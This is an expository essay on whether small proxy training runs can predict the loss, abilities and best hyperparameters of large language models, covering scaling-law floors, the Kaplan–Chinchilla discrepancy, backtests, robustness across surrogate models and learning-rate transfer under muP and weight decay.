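A failed test can expose a wrong formula. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a test on Pythia, a family of openly available language models of different sizes. A power law without a floor, which implies that loss can fall to zero, underestimated the 12-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.50. Adding a floor reduced the average error on held-out models from 22% to 6% for the standard Pythia models, and from 22% to 10% for versions trained on data with duplicates removed. The small runs therefore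 contained useful information, but the first formula extrapolated it badly.

The held-out models have to differ from the fitted ones in the same way the target does. *Skaling* (2026) held out the largest models, then the runs with the most data among the remaining models, and finally seven runs with up to 25 billion parameters that were well beyond the rest in both model size and data. A formula could pass when only the model grows and still fail when the data grow too, so the third set is the relevant test for a target that is larger in both.

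Passing at 9 billion parameters still leaves a factor of 100 in compute. The usual formula for loss at compute $C$ is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the floor. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows how uncertainty about the exponent $\alpha$ grows with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs. Suppose the curve is exactly right at the largest pilot run but $\alpha$ is wrong by 0.01. At 100 times the compute, the predicted loss above the floor will be wrong by about 5%, and at 10,000 times by about 10%. Uncertainty about the floor adds to this, and a change in the data or the training method may produce a different curve altogether. More pilot runs can reduce the first two problems, but they can't rule out the third. This is why König and colleagues say that only experiments at a larger scale can verify predictability across scale.

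The reasoning score may also be uninformative for a small model. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* notes that reasoning abilities often appear reliably only above 7 billion parameters. A 1-billion-parameter model might therefore score close to zero with or without the extra mathematics, even if it would help a larger model a great deal.

Adding larger pilot runs doesn't always solve this. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a test of school mathematics problems, on which a model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOPs scored 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to runs of at most $10^{20}$ FLOPs gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including runs of up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs, a tenth of the target's compute, reduced the error only to 12 points. Giving the models hints, so that even small ones solved some problems, brought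 the forecast from runs of at most $10^{20}$ FLOPs to within 3 points. Hints let the developer see an effect in small models, but a score with hints is a different outcome from a score without them, so the developer must also show that the two scores are related in the same way after adding the mathematics.

### Replaying a past forecast

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models (2025)* describes a backtest with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, which took about $2.16 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs to train. Researchers held out its result and predicted how often it would solve test problems by fitting a curve to models trained with less compute. They repeated this while progressively lowering the maximum compute of the models in the fit. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. When it included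 only models below that range, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable.

A 90-billion-parameter run takes 8,100 times as much compute as a 1-billion-parameter run, under the same assumption about data as before. The Pythia result covers one family of models on one benchmark, so the factor of 100 isn't a general limit. But a developer who wanted to extrapolate a score over a factor of 8,100 would need a backtest over a similar range, and the Pythia result gives little reason to expect one to succeed.

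A more basic difficulty with backtesting the claim about mathematics is that it concerns the difference between two large models that are alike except for the extra text. Companies seldom train such pairs, for the same reason that they use surrogates. Published models of similar size differ in their architecture, their other data and when they were trained. A backtest against them could show that a formula predicts scores well without showing whether it predicts the effect of adding mathematics.

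Hindsight can also distort a backtest, because anyone who knows the held-out model's score can keep trying formulas until one happens to predict it. To prevent this, forecasters can fix the formula on some model families and test it on others, or write down the prediction before anyone trains the held-out model. Even then, success in a backtest may not carry over to a model with an unfamiliar recipe.

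### Agreement among false models

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposed a way to test a model without waiting for an outcome. Every manageable model of a population contains false assumptions, so a result may come from one of those rather than from the biology. Levins therefore studied the same problem with several models that shared a biological assumption but made different simplifications. If all of them gave the same result, he called it a robust theorem.

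His example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. One model had two separate habitats, another had a continuous range of environments, and a third added genetics, with one gene in two variants. All three supported the claim, so it could not depend on having exactly two habitats or on leaving out genes.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why agreement among false models is weaker evidence than it seems. If someone stands on several scales from different manufacturers and each shows 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because the weight causes the readings. Models don't measure anything this way, so a conclusion's truth can't by itself explain why several false models reach it. Even the inference from the scales fails if they share a fault.

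A shared fault can make surrogates much more likely to all be wrong together. Suppose each of five surrogates has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance of an error that affects all of them, they will all be wrong at least 5% of the time, even if another fifty surrogates with the same weakness are added.

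A developer could add mathematical text to the training data of five 1-billion-parameter models with different architectures and find a gain in each. This would show that the gain doesn't depend on one architecture, but all five models are small. The developer would learn more by pre-training one small model with the extra text and fine-tuning an existing 90-billion-parameter model on it. The first result might not hold for larger models, and the second might not hold when the text is added during pre-training, so an objection to one doesn't automatically apply to the other. König and colleagues likewise recommend combining research strategies that have different weaknesses.

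Even these two experiments could share an error. If the extra text contains near-copies of the test questions, both models may score higher without reasoning any better. The ideal experiment at full size would have the same flaw, so comparing the surrogates with it won't reveal the problem. The developer could detect it by testing the models on questions written after the data was collected.

### Restoring one simplification at a time

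Agreement among several surrogates may not reveal which simplification produced a result. Restoring the simplifications one by one can. Levins gives an example in which a single added term is enough to overturn a conclusion. In the standard equation for a population of size $x$,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r x (K - x)}{K}$$

$r$ is the growth rate and $K$ is the number that the environment can support. When $K$ varies, a high growth rate makes the population crash faster whenever there are too many animals, and the equation implies that fast-growing species have smaller populations on average. But the equation leaves out predators. If they remove a fixed share $p$ of the animals, the right-hand side gains a term $-px$, and for constant $K$ the population settles at

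$$x = K\left(1 - \frac{p}{r}\right)$$

With $p = 0.1$, a species with a growth rate of 0.5 settles at 80% of $K$ and one with a growth rate of 1 settles at 90%, so the faster-growing species now has the larger population. Levins called the original result fragile and said that nobody could assert it as a biological fact.

The small model in the mathematics example also trains on fewer tokens than the target will, and it may skip the reinforcement learning that the target will get afterwards. The developer can add back either the missing tokens or the reinforcement learning at 1 billion parameters. If the gain disappears after reinforcement learning, the original result came from stopping too early. The developer can also keep all 90 billion parameters and train on far fewer tokens, a shortcut that König and colleagues call under-training.

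Neither experiment combines full size with full training, though, and simplifications can interact. The gain might persist with longer training in a small model, and with greater size in a briefly trained one, but disappear when the two are combined. With three simplifications, testing the plain surrogate and then undoing each simplification on its own takes four set-ups. Testing every combination takes eight, some of which would be as expensive as the target.

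Some simplifications can't be undone in this way, such as the infinite width that makes some theories of neural networks solvable. Harris distinguishes assumptions of this kind, which only keep the mathematics manageable, from those that leave out a real influence. Researchers can add a missing influence, such as limited food, to the model.

### Changing only the method of construction

To test whether a result is a construction artefact, researchers can build versions of the surrogate that differ only in the suspect step. In the privacy case, they could give small models the same records either once during pre-training or many times during fine-tuning, and compare the leakage. Both are practical at 1 billion parameters, whereas in the large model fine-tuning has to replace pre-training. The comparison measures how much that replacement distorts the result in a small model, but whether the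 distortion is the same in a large one is again a question of external validity.

The claim about mathematics needs a control of this kind because "adding mathematical text" can mean several things. If the total amount of training text is fixed, the added mathematics replaces other pages. A developer can train another small model that replaces those same pages with well-written text on other subjects. If its reasoning score rises just as much, the gain came from better writing or from removing bad pages, not from anything special about mathematics. The mathematics could also be spread evenly through training or all come at the end. If only the late version improves the score, the experiment doesn't support a plan to spread the mathematics evenly through a 90-billion-parameter run.

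These controls depend on how closely the versions match. A developer who gives two models the same number of passes over the mathematics may still find that one learned it much better than the other. To get them to learn it equally well, the developer would have to use different numbers of passes, and the models would then differ in more than timing. The same difficulty arises with model organisms when researchers instil one behaviour by several methods and it turns out stronger in some models than in others.

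## Can small training runs predict the loss of a large one?

Small-scale proxies have been most successful at predicting loss, which usually changes smoothly as developers add parameters and data. Whether a given loss brings a given ability is a separate problem. Researchers most often describe the fall in loss with a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised in 2022:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

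Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. $A$ and $B$ set how large these two terms are, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

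To find the five constants, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and choose the values that make the formula best fit the measured losses. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the constants that the research organisation Epoch AI obtained by refitting Hoffmann's data: $E$ = 1.817, $A$ = 482, $B$ = 2,085, $\alpha$ = 0.348 and $\beta$ = 0.366. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.817, 0.357 and 0.356, which add up to a loss of 2.53. A model ten times larger would reach 2.33 on the same text, and no model, however large, could get below 2.17 without more text.

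### Why the formula is only a description

Researchers use the formula because it is short and fits the measurements fairly well. It contains nothing about layers, gradients or grammar. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. Theories of where the exponents come from mostly concern much simpler networks.

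There is good evidence that loss falls roughly as a power law with a floor as data grow. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on several kinds of sequence and found that this curve had a squared error 50 to 100 times smaller than an exponential decay with a floor.

The exact formula has less support. Barkeshli and colleagues also reanalysed about 240 of Hoffmann's runs, fitting four-fifths of them and testing on the rest. General-purpose regression methods, which don't assume a formula, had roughly half the squared error of the standard formula. When they fitted a separate curve for each model size, the exponent for data mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6, although the standard formula assumes that it is the same at every size. They recommend replacing the formula with regression. But they picked the test runs at random,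 so the test runs lay in the same range as the runs used for fitting. Good results within that range give no particular reason to expect a flexible regression to stay accurate at a thousand times the compute.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits a quite different formula to the Pythia models, with separate terms for the network's width, its depth and the length of training, plus a floor. The paper fixes the exponent for training time at one-third, and when it lets the exponent vary for four of the models, the fitted values are between 0.31 and 0.37.

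A better formula may also lose its advantage when predicting runs far larger than those it was fitted to. On one large set of runs, the formula proposed in *Skaling* had about a third of the standard formula's error on larger models and less than half its error on runs with more data. On the seven runs with both far larger models and far more data than the rest, the two formulas' errors were nearly equal. When the researchers fitted both formulas to a different selection of the runs, the new one was much better on those seven too, so its advantage there depended on which small runs were used in the fit.

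### Two forecasts that worked

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful prediction. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same methods as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI used the fitted curve to predict the model's final loss on some of the company's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

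OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was a long extrapolation. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives an exponent of about 0.120 for the points in OpenAI's graph when the fit includes a floor on the loss. With that exponent, a model with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute has about three times as much loss above the floor as GPT-4 does, so a forecast that assumed little change would have been wrong.

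OpenAI published a graph but did not give the error as a number, and it withheld GPT-4's size, compute and training data, so nobody outside the company could repeat the forecast. It had also spent much of the project making training behave predictably at every size. The forecast is good evidence that a carefully engineered family of models can follow one curve over a very large range, but weaker evidence about models whose developers change their methods between the small runs and the large one.

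König and colleagues cite a similar success by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used about 1,000 times less compute. Both models are now old, and both forecasts were about pre-training. They also cite several studies in which a scaling law for model size and data held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. A developer who adds more computer code to the mix may therefore need to refit the curve.

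We cannot estimate how often such forecasts succeed from two published successes, because companies have little reason to publicise failures. The field's most expensive known error was about how to allocate compute, and it came from published scaling laws.

### How small runs led to opposite advice

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Since compute is roughly $C = 6ND$, choosing $N$ also determines $D$. Substituting $D = C/6N$ into the standard formula and finding the lowest loss gives

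$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the best model size and the best amount of text both grow with the square root of compute.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that as training compute $C$ increases, model size should grow as $C^{0.73}$ and data only as $C^{0.27}$. Hoffmann's group later put both exponents at about 0.50. For a developer whose compute grows 100-fold, Kaplan's exponents imply a model 29 times larger and 3.5 times as much text, while Hoffmann's imply a tenfold increase in both.

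Kaplan's advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann's group tested its own advice by training Chinchilla, which has about 70 billion parameters and outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

Pearce and Song trace much of the disagreement to what each group counted as a parameter. Kaplan's group left out the embeddings, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. If $n$ is the number of other parameters, Pearce and Song approximate the total as

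$$N = n + 47{,}491\,n^{1/3}$$

The embeddings make up about half of the total when $n$ is 10 million, but only about 0.3% when it is 70 billion. Leaving them out therefore hardly matters for a large model, but it distorts comparisons between small ones.

To measure the distortion, Pearce and Song assumed that Hoffmann's law was correct and used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models, with between 790 and 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters. They then analysed these curves without the embeddings, as Kaplan's group had done. The exponent for model size was 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with Hoffmann's, even though the constants implied 0.51 and 0.46. Without the embeddings, the relation between compute and the best model size is no longer a power law, but a power law with too large an exponent fits it over the range of small models.

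Pearce and Song also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74, so the high exponent was an artefact of how the parameters were counted.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found further causes. They trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters, first imitating Kaplan's set-up and then correcting one thing after another. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed like this:

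| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate towards the end of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune each size separately, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

The exponent in the imitation of Kaplan's work starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's group got 0.88 before correcting for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each update.

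The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. Omitting it understates the compute of the larger models by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs to its full value. Kaplan's group used the same warm-up for every model, equivalent to about 1.6 billion tokens in Porian's replication. At small budgets, that was longer than the entire training run should have been, so small models needed extra text to get past it. The fixed batch size caused a similar problem, because it left small models with only a few hundred updates.

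These errors made the best ratio of text to model size seem to vary widely with compute. The ratio ranged from 8 to 1,536 tokens per parameter in the imitation, but stayed between 14 and 16 after tuning.

Hoffmann's group had suspected a different cause, that Kaplan's group had not adjusted the learning-rate decay to the length of each run. As the table shows, correcting this moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced most of the discrepancy in two-layer transformers by leaving out the embeddings, without changing the learning-rate schedule. They suggest that the other causes may matter more in deeper networks. How much each cause contributed is still unsettled, but all the distortions grow as models shrink.

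Porian's study made the correction with models of at most 901 million parameters. After tuning, these models led to the same advice as Hoffmann's study, which had used models of up to 16 billion.

### How much tuning the smallest models need

Lourie and colleagues used much smaller models, some with as few as 4 million parameters, to forecast the loss of a 268-million-parameter model. At each size they trained models with many randomly chosen combinations of hyperparameters, because the formula is meant to describe the best loss a model of that size can reach.

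With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit one. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. It became accurate only with 256. Researchers who try only a handful of settings may therefore mistake the effect of poor settings for evidence that small models don't follow a scaling law.

Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries with the larger model therefore have a 73% chance of including at least one such combination, while the smaller model needs 16 tries for the same chance.

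Some directions in the space of hyperparameters hardly affect the loss, so what matters is the effective number of hyperparameters, $\gamma$. Lourie and colleagues estimate that the gap between the best loss found in $M$ random runs and the best possible loss shrinks as

$$\text{gap} \propto M^{-2/\gamma}$$

Doubling the number of runs reduces the gap by 29% if $\gamma$ is 4 and by 75% if $\gamma$ is 1. In the experiments, $\gamma$ fell towards 1 as models grew. The smallest models therefore need the most runs, but they also take the least compute to train. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

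Other choices affected the loss forecasts to very different degrees. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and found that each gave a reasonable scaling law. This need not contradict Pearce and Song, who studied how to divide compute between model size and data. Lowering the learning rate during training reduced the squared error of the loss forecast by 98%, although Porian and colleagues found that it barely changed the best division of compute. A simplification that works for predicting loss may therefore not work for predicting the best division of compute, or vice versa.

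Even well-tuned models have small errors, and extrapolation magnifies them. Suppose a developer knows the floor, so that the loss above it forms a straight line on logarithmic axes, and fits that line to four models, each twice the size of the last, from 4 to 34 million parameters. If poor tuning has made the smallest model's loss above the floor 1% too high, an ordinary least-squares fit will predict a loss above the floor that is 1.1% too low at 268 million parameters and 2.9% too low at 17 billion.

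Errors at the two ends of the fitted range affect the forecast most, so Lourie and colleagues propose putting more tuning effort there than in the middle, though they have not yet tested this. Their successful test covered a factor of about 8 in model size, or roughly 60 in compute if data grows in proportion. Beyond that range, they advise against choosing a model by its extrapolated loss, because their estimates of the loss floor are too uncertain.

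### What happens without a floor

An invented example shows why the floor matters even when a curve without one seems to fit. Suppose the true loss at compute $C$, in arbitrary units, is

$$L(C) = 1.7 + 2C^{-0.15}$$

A developer who doesn't know this measures the loss at $C$ = 1 and $C$ = 100 and fits a pure power law through the two points, which gives $L(C) = 3.70\,C^{-0.068}$.

| Compute | True loss | Pure power law | Error |
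|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | none |
| 10 | 3.12 | 3.16 | 1.5% too high |
| 100 | 2.70 | 2.70 | none |
| 1,000 | 2.41 | 2.31 | 4% too low |
| 10,000 | 2.20 | 1.97 | 10% too low |
| 100,000 | 2.06 | 1.69 | 18% too low |

If the developer checks the curve against a third run at $C$ = 10, the prediction is off by only 1.5%, which could easily be mistaken for noise. At $C$ = 100,000, the curve predicts a loss below the floor of 1.7, which no amount of compute could achieve. The fitted exponent is also less than half the true one, because a pure power law has no term for the floor and can fit the small runs only by falling more slowly. But it never levels off, so its predictions eventually become too low.

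Adding a floor to the formula helps a great deal, even if the small runs cannot locate it precisely. Suppose the developer fits a curve with a floor through the first three points, but the measurement at $C$ = 10 is 0.5% too high. The estimated floor drops from 1.70 to 1.38, while the forecast for $C$ = 100,000 drops only from 2.06 to 1.95. If the measurement is 0.5% too low, the floor comes out at 1.92 and the forecast at 2.15. The forecasts are within about 5% of the truth despite the poor estimates of the floor, because an error in the exponent partly offsets the error in the floor. The errors offset each other less at larger values of $C$, where the predicted loss approaches the floor.

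The same thing happens with real models. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error almost ten times larger. This also helps explain the failed Pythia forecast in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*.

OpenAI's points for GPT-4 show a similar difference. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a pure power law gives an exponent of 0.067 and accounts for 96% of the variation in the losses. Adding a floor raises the exponent to 0.120 and the variation accounted for to 99.99%. The points cover about ten orders of magnitude in compute, roughly six of them within the range of OpenAI's small models, so the bend in the curve is easy to see. Lourie's small models covered less than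 two orders of magnitude, so it is not surprising that their estimates of the floor varied so much.

Kaplan's group and Hoffmann's also disagreed about how quickly loss falls as compute increases. Kaplan's exponent was 0.057 and Hoffmann's was 0.178. Pearce and Song attribute the difference to Kaplan's group using a formula with no floor on the loss, not counting embeddings, and studying small models.

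A floor can improve a forecast without being the true limit of predictability. Every model in the Pythia fit was trained on the same amount of text, so the fitted floor includes any loss that more text would have removed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) trained networks to compress a language model's internal activity and reconstruct it. A large enough network can reconstruct its input perfectly, so the curve should have no floor, but leaving the floor out made the fit substantially worse. The paper suggests that part of the activity may have so little structure that the networks learn it extremely slowly, and a very slow decline can look like a floor over the measured range.

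Two fits to Hoffmann's data show how much the floor can affect a forecast for a frontier model. The floor is 1.693 with his group's published constants and 1.817 with Epoch AI's. Both sets give a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. For a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, his group's constants give 1.79 and Epoch AI's give 1.88. The difference between those two forecasts is larger than the 0.06 by which further scaling could still lower the loss under Epoch AI's constants.

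## Do choices made on a small model remain right for a large one?

Experiments on a small model can predict a large model's loss poorly and still identify the better of two options, if the prediction error is about the same for both. Developers rely on this when they use small models to choose a learning rate or training text.

Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026), in *σTransfer*, prove a bound on how much worse a large model can do when a choice is made on a small one. If each option's loss differs between the two models by at most $\varepsilon$, the option that is best on the small model gives the large model a loss at most $2\varepsilon$ above the lowest it could reach. The gap can reach $2\varepsilon$ if the small model's loss is $\varepsilon$ too low for the chosen option and $\varepsilon$ too high for the one that is best on the large model. Subtracting the same number from all the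 small model's losses doesn't change which is lowest, so only the part of the error that varies between options matters. Suppose a small model reaches losses of 3.10, 3.00 and 3.05 at three learning rates, and a large model would reach 2.41, 2.30 and 2.36. Subtracting 0.69 from the small model's losses leaves errors of at most 0.01, so the bound guarantees that the learning rate chosen on the small model gives the large model a loss within 0.02 of the lowest of the three.

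The bound also covers the opposite case, in which a surrogate predicts every loss accurately but ranks the wrong option first. This can happen only when the options have nearly equal losses, so choosing the wrong one raises the loss only slightly. An increase of 0.02 can still matter for a very large model, because further scaling may lower its loss by only a few hundredths.

Small errors in the learning rate matter especially little because the loss curve is flat near its lowest point. Close to the best rate, the extra loss grows roughly with the square of the error, measured in doublings. If doubling the best rate adds 0.02 to the loss, a rate 41% too high, which is half a doubling, adds only about 0.005.

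### What happens as a network widens

A network's width is the number of units in each layer. A unit in one layer receives signals $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the $n$ units below it and adds them up, each multiplied by a weight:

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j$$

Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the typical size of the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Developers therefore scale the initial weights by $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps $h$ about the same size at every width.

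The changes that training makes to the weights don't cancel in this way. To raise $h$, a training step increases the weights on positive signals and decreases the weights on negative ones, so every term pushes in the same direction. Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. The change in $h$ is then about

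$$\Delta h \approx \eta \sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j|$$

which grows in proportion to $n$. If a developer widens a network from 128 to 2,048 units, the same learning rate changes $h$ by 16 times as much at each step. A rate that suited the narrow network may make the wide one overshoot.

A parametrization is a set of rules for changing the initial weights and learning rates with width. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the ratio of the widths, here 16. The embedding table keeps its full rate, because the network looks up one row for each token and doesn't sum over the width. μP also makes the output layer's initial weights smaller and changes a scaling factor in attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. It is called "maximal update" because it aims to let every layer change as much as possible without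 the signals growing uncontrollably.

With these rules, a network trained for a fixed number of steps approaches a limit as its width goes to infinity. Its representations keep changing during training, unlike those in the square-root version of the infinite-width theory. The curve of final loss against learning rate also approaches a limit, and so does the learning rate at its lowest point. Two wide enough networks should therefore have nearly the same best learning rate, before μP scales it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reports that a width of about 500 is often sufficient in practice.

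Greg Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). According to Microsoft's *Maximal Update Parametrization (μP)*, the large model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as pre-training. This shows that the transferred settings were good, but confirming that they were the best would require tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter model directly.

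### How fast the best setting has to settle

A best learning rate that settles only at enormous widths is no help to someone tuning a small model. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, therefore compare two speeds. Suppose the best loss at width $n$ is still $a_n$ away from its infinite-width value, and the best setting is still $b_n$ away from its own:

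$$a_n \propto n^{-\alpha}, \qquad b_n \propto n^{-\beta}$$

Because the loss curve is flat near its lowest point, using the width-$n$ setting in an infinitely wide network raises the loss by an amount proportional to $b_n^2$, or $n^{-2\beta}$. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if this increase shrinks faster than the loss gap as width grows, which means that $\beta > \alpha/2$. If both exponents are 1, making the network four times as wide cuts the loss gap to a quarter, but cuts the increase from transferring the learning rate to a sixteenth. The learning rate then becomes reliable at a much smaller width than the loss does.

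They also prove that transfer saves compute only under the same condition. Suppose there is one hyperparameter, training cost grows with the square of the width, and both exponents equal 1. With 1,000 times the compute, a developer can reduce the loss gap about 16-fold by tuning directly at the final width, or about 32-fold by tuning a narrower model and transferring the setting. If $\beta$ is only 0.5, transfer has no such advantage.

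μP doesn't guarantee fast transfer. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network on an artificial task under μP and found that the best learning rate jumped abruptly at a width of 8,192. The best rate for narrower networks was clearly wrong for wider ones. Someone who had tested a whole series of smaller widths and found that they agreed would have had no warning.

To explain why transfer usually works better in language models, Ghosh and colleagues split the fall in loss into two parts. At each layer, they picked out the few directions of weight change that lowered the loss most. In transformers of increasing width, these directions contributed most of the improvement, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks, especially late in training. Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that the leading directions determine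 the best learning rate, while the others account for most of a larger model's advantage. If so, the best learning rate for a small model can also be right for a large one, even though the small model lacks much of what makes the large one better. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the improvement was spread over many more directions, so this explanation may not apply to Muon.

### Which part of the method does the work

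*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) compares μP with an ordinary parametrization that gives every layer the same learning rate. It measures how well a simple formula fits the losses across widths and learning rates, whether errors in the transferred learning rate do relatively more harm as width grows, and how much a parametrization worsens the final loss.

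Kalra and Barkeshli trained models with widths from 128 to 2,048 for 10,000 steps. The ordinary parametrization did nearly as well as μP on the last two measures, but its fitting error was about three times as large because training was unstable near the best learning rate. Both parametrizations divided the hidden layers' learning rate by the width, but they differed in four other ways, and Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of these differences.

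| Difference | Ordinary | μP | Effect of adding only this change to the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | falls as $1/n$ | constant | matches μP on all three measures |
| Variance of the output layer's initial weights | falls as $1/n$ | falls as $1/n^2$ | negligible |
| Learning rate of the normalisation layers | falls as $1/n$ | constant | more instability |
| Attention scaling, for heads of size $d$ | $1/\sqrt{d}$ | $1/d$ | errors in the transferred rate cost relatively more at large widths |

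Lowering the embedding layer's learning rate in μP brought the instability back. Another experiment started with the ordinary parametrization and raised that rate partway through training. Raising it early removed the instability and improved the final loss. Nearly all of μP's measured advantage in these models therefore came from giving the embedding layer a higher learning rate.

The comparison used one architecture and one dataset, with models of at most about a billion parameters and a single random seed for each configuration. It also didn't test μP's rule for the hidden layers, since both versions followed it.

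### Is the theory right for the reason it gives?

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested the hidden-layer rule. For a layer with weights $W$ and outputs $Y$, they write the relative change in its outputs as

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|} = r\,\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}$$

where $r$ is the alignment ratio, which measures how much more closely the update lines up with the layer's inputs than the existing weights do. μP assumes that $r$ grows with the square root of width, because the weights are random and line up with the inputs only by chance. If a network is 16 times as wide, its relative updates then have to be 4 times smaller.

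This was true only briefly when Kosson and colleagues trained Llama-style language models. The alignment ratio soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. From then on, the relative updates should have been the same at both widths, so μP's rule would have made the wide network learn too slowly.

Part of the reason is that the theory takes width to infinity while the number of examples per training step stays fixed. Each example's update also changes the outputs for the other examples. In a simplified case with $B$ unrelated examples and a width of $C$, these side effects total about $\sqrt{B/C}$ times the direct effect, so they vanish when $C$ is much larger than $B$. But Kosson and colleagues used about 1.05 million tokens per step and widths of at most 6,144. Even at the largest width, by this estimate, the side effects are about 13 times as large as the direct effect. The alignment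 that the theory assumes is therefore partly an artefact of the infinite-width limit.

Learning rates nevertheless transferred well because of weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In the usual version, each step multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. The weights eventually settle at a size where the shrinking balances the updates, and the relative updates are then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If a developer divides $\eta$ by 16 and keeps $\lambda$ fixed, the relative updates become 4 times smaller, as μP prescribes. If the developer also multiplies $\lambda$ by 16, $\eta\lambda$ stays the same and μP's scaling disappears later in training. In experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well when $\lambda$ was increased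 in this way and poorly when it was kept fixed.

They conclude that μP's learning-rate scaling acts mainly as an extra warm-up, which keeps updates small at the start and has less effect as training continues. To check this, they removed the scaling and lengthened the warm-up instead. Increasing the learning rate linearly over half the run still gave poor transfer. An exponential increase could give good transfer, but it was somewhat less stable at high learning rates.

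So the theory led developers to a useful rule, but largely for the wrong reason. The reason matters when conditions change, because a developer who believed the original explanation would not know to increase weight decay with width, and could choose a poor learning rate for the large model.

Weight decay may not be the whole explanation either. Kalra and Barkeshli found that some stable parametrizations transferred well without it, and that it could not fully fix an unstable one. When they trained every model for the same number of steps, weight decay made the losses easier to fit but worsened the final loss. When they increased the data in proportion to model size, weight decay no longer worsened the final loss, but errors in the transferred learning rate did relatively more harm at large widths. They suspect that nobody yet knows how weight decay should scale in that case.

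### Larger models and longer training

Developers usually make a model deeper and train it on more data when they make it wider. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether learning rates transfer across depth. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) calls longer training a major challenge for transfer.

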